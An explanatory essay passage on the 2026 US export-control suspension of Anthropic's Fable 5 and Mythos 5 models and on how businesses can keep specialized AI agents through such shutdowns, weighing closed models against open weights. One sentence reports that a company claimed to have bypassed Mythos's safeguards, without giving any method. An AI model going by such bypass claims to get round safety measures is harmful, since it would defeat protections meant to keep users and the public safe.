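On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models. The US Commerce Department had put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and applied to the company's foreign employees too. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports, citing a person close to the company, that it had 90 minutes to do so.

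An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The models had been out for only three days (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*), so customers had little accumulated learning to lose. The episode is better evidence of how little warning a firm may get. Anthropic's other models still worked, and a business with its instructions, notes and tests in its own files could have moved to one of them that night. A business that relied on an adapter for Fable would have had to start retraining for another model. It couldn't have used distillation unless it had already saved the old agent's answers. The Stack connects the shutdown to the replacement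 test Nadella published two days later.

When Fable 5 came back on July 1, Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Some users complained of worse results, and Anthropic acknowledged that some routine programming tasks would also go to the older model. A customer that switched back could therefore have been using a different agent under the same name. The private test is worth repeating whenever a provider changes the service, even if it doesn't announce a new model.

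*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch."

Customers of a closed model usually can't protect themselves by holding the adapter. The provider normally keeps it, because it works only with weights that the provider doesn't release. The provider also decides when to retire the base model. With open weights, the insurer can store the model, the adapter, the notes and the claims on its own machines. It can run the old and new models side by side for as long as it likes, which leaves time for retraining, testing and distillation. A government could still ban a firm from using a foreign model, but it couldn't remotely switch off the firm's copy.

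Demand for such models was strong at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week of the shutdown, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering access to many companies' models, all came from China.

To get this control, a business usually has to accept a somewhat weaker model and the work of running it. Running a large model on its own GPUs could cost the insurer tens of thousands of dollars a year, though it could instead rent space on a service that runs the same open model for many customers.

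For specialized work, using a somewhat weaker model may do less harm than losing what the agent has learned. In the film-tagging test, moving to a new generation of models didn't make up for losing what the old ones had learned from fewer than 200 examples per person. That test used small models and concerned a matter of taste, where general ability matters little. An insurer could check how far the result applies to claims by running its private test on two agents: the newest closed model with its notes, and an open model with its notes and its own adapter.
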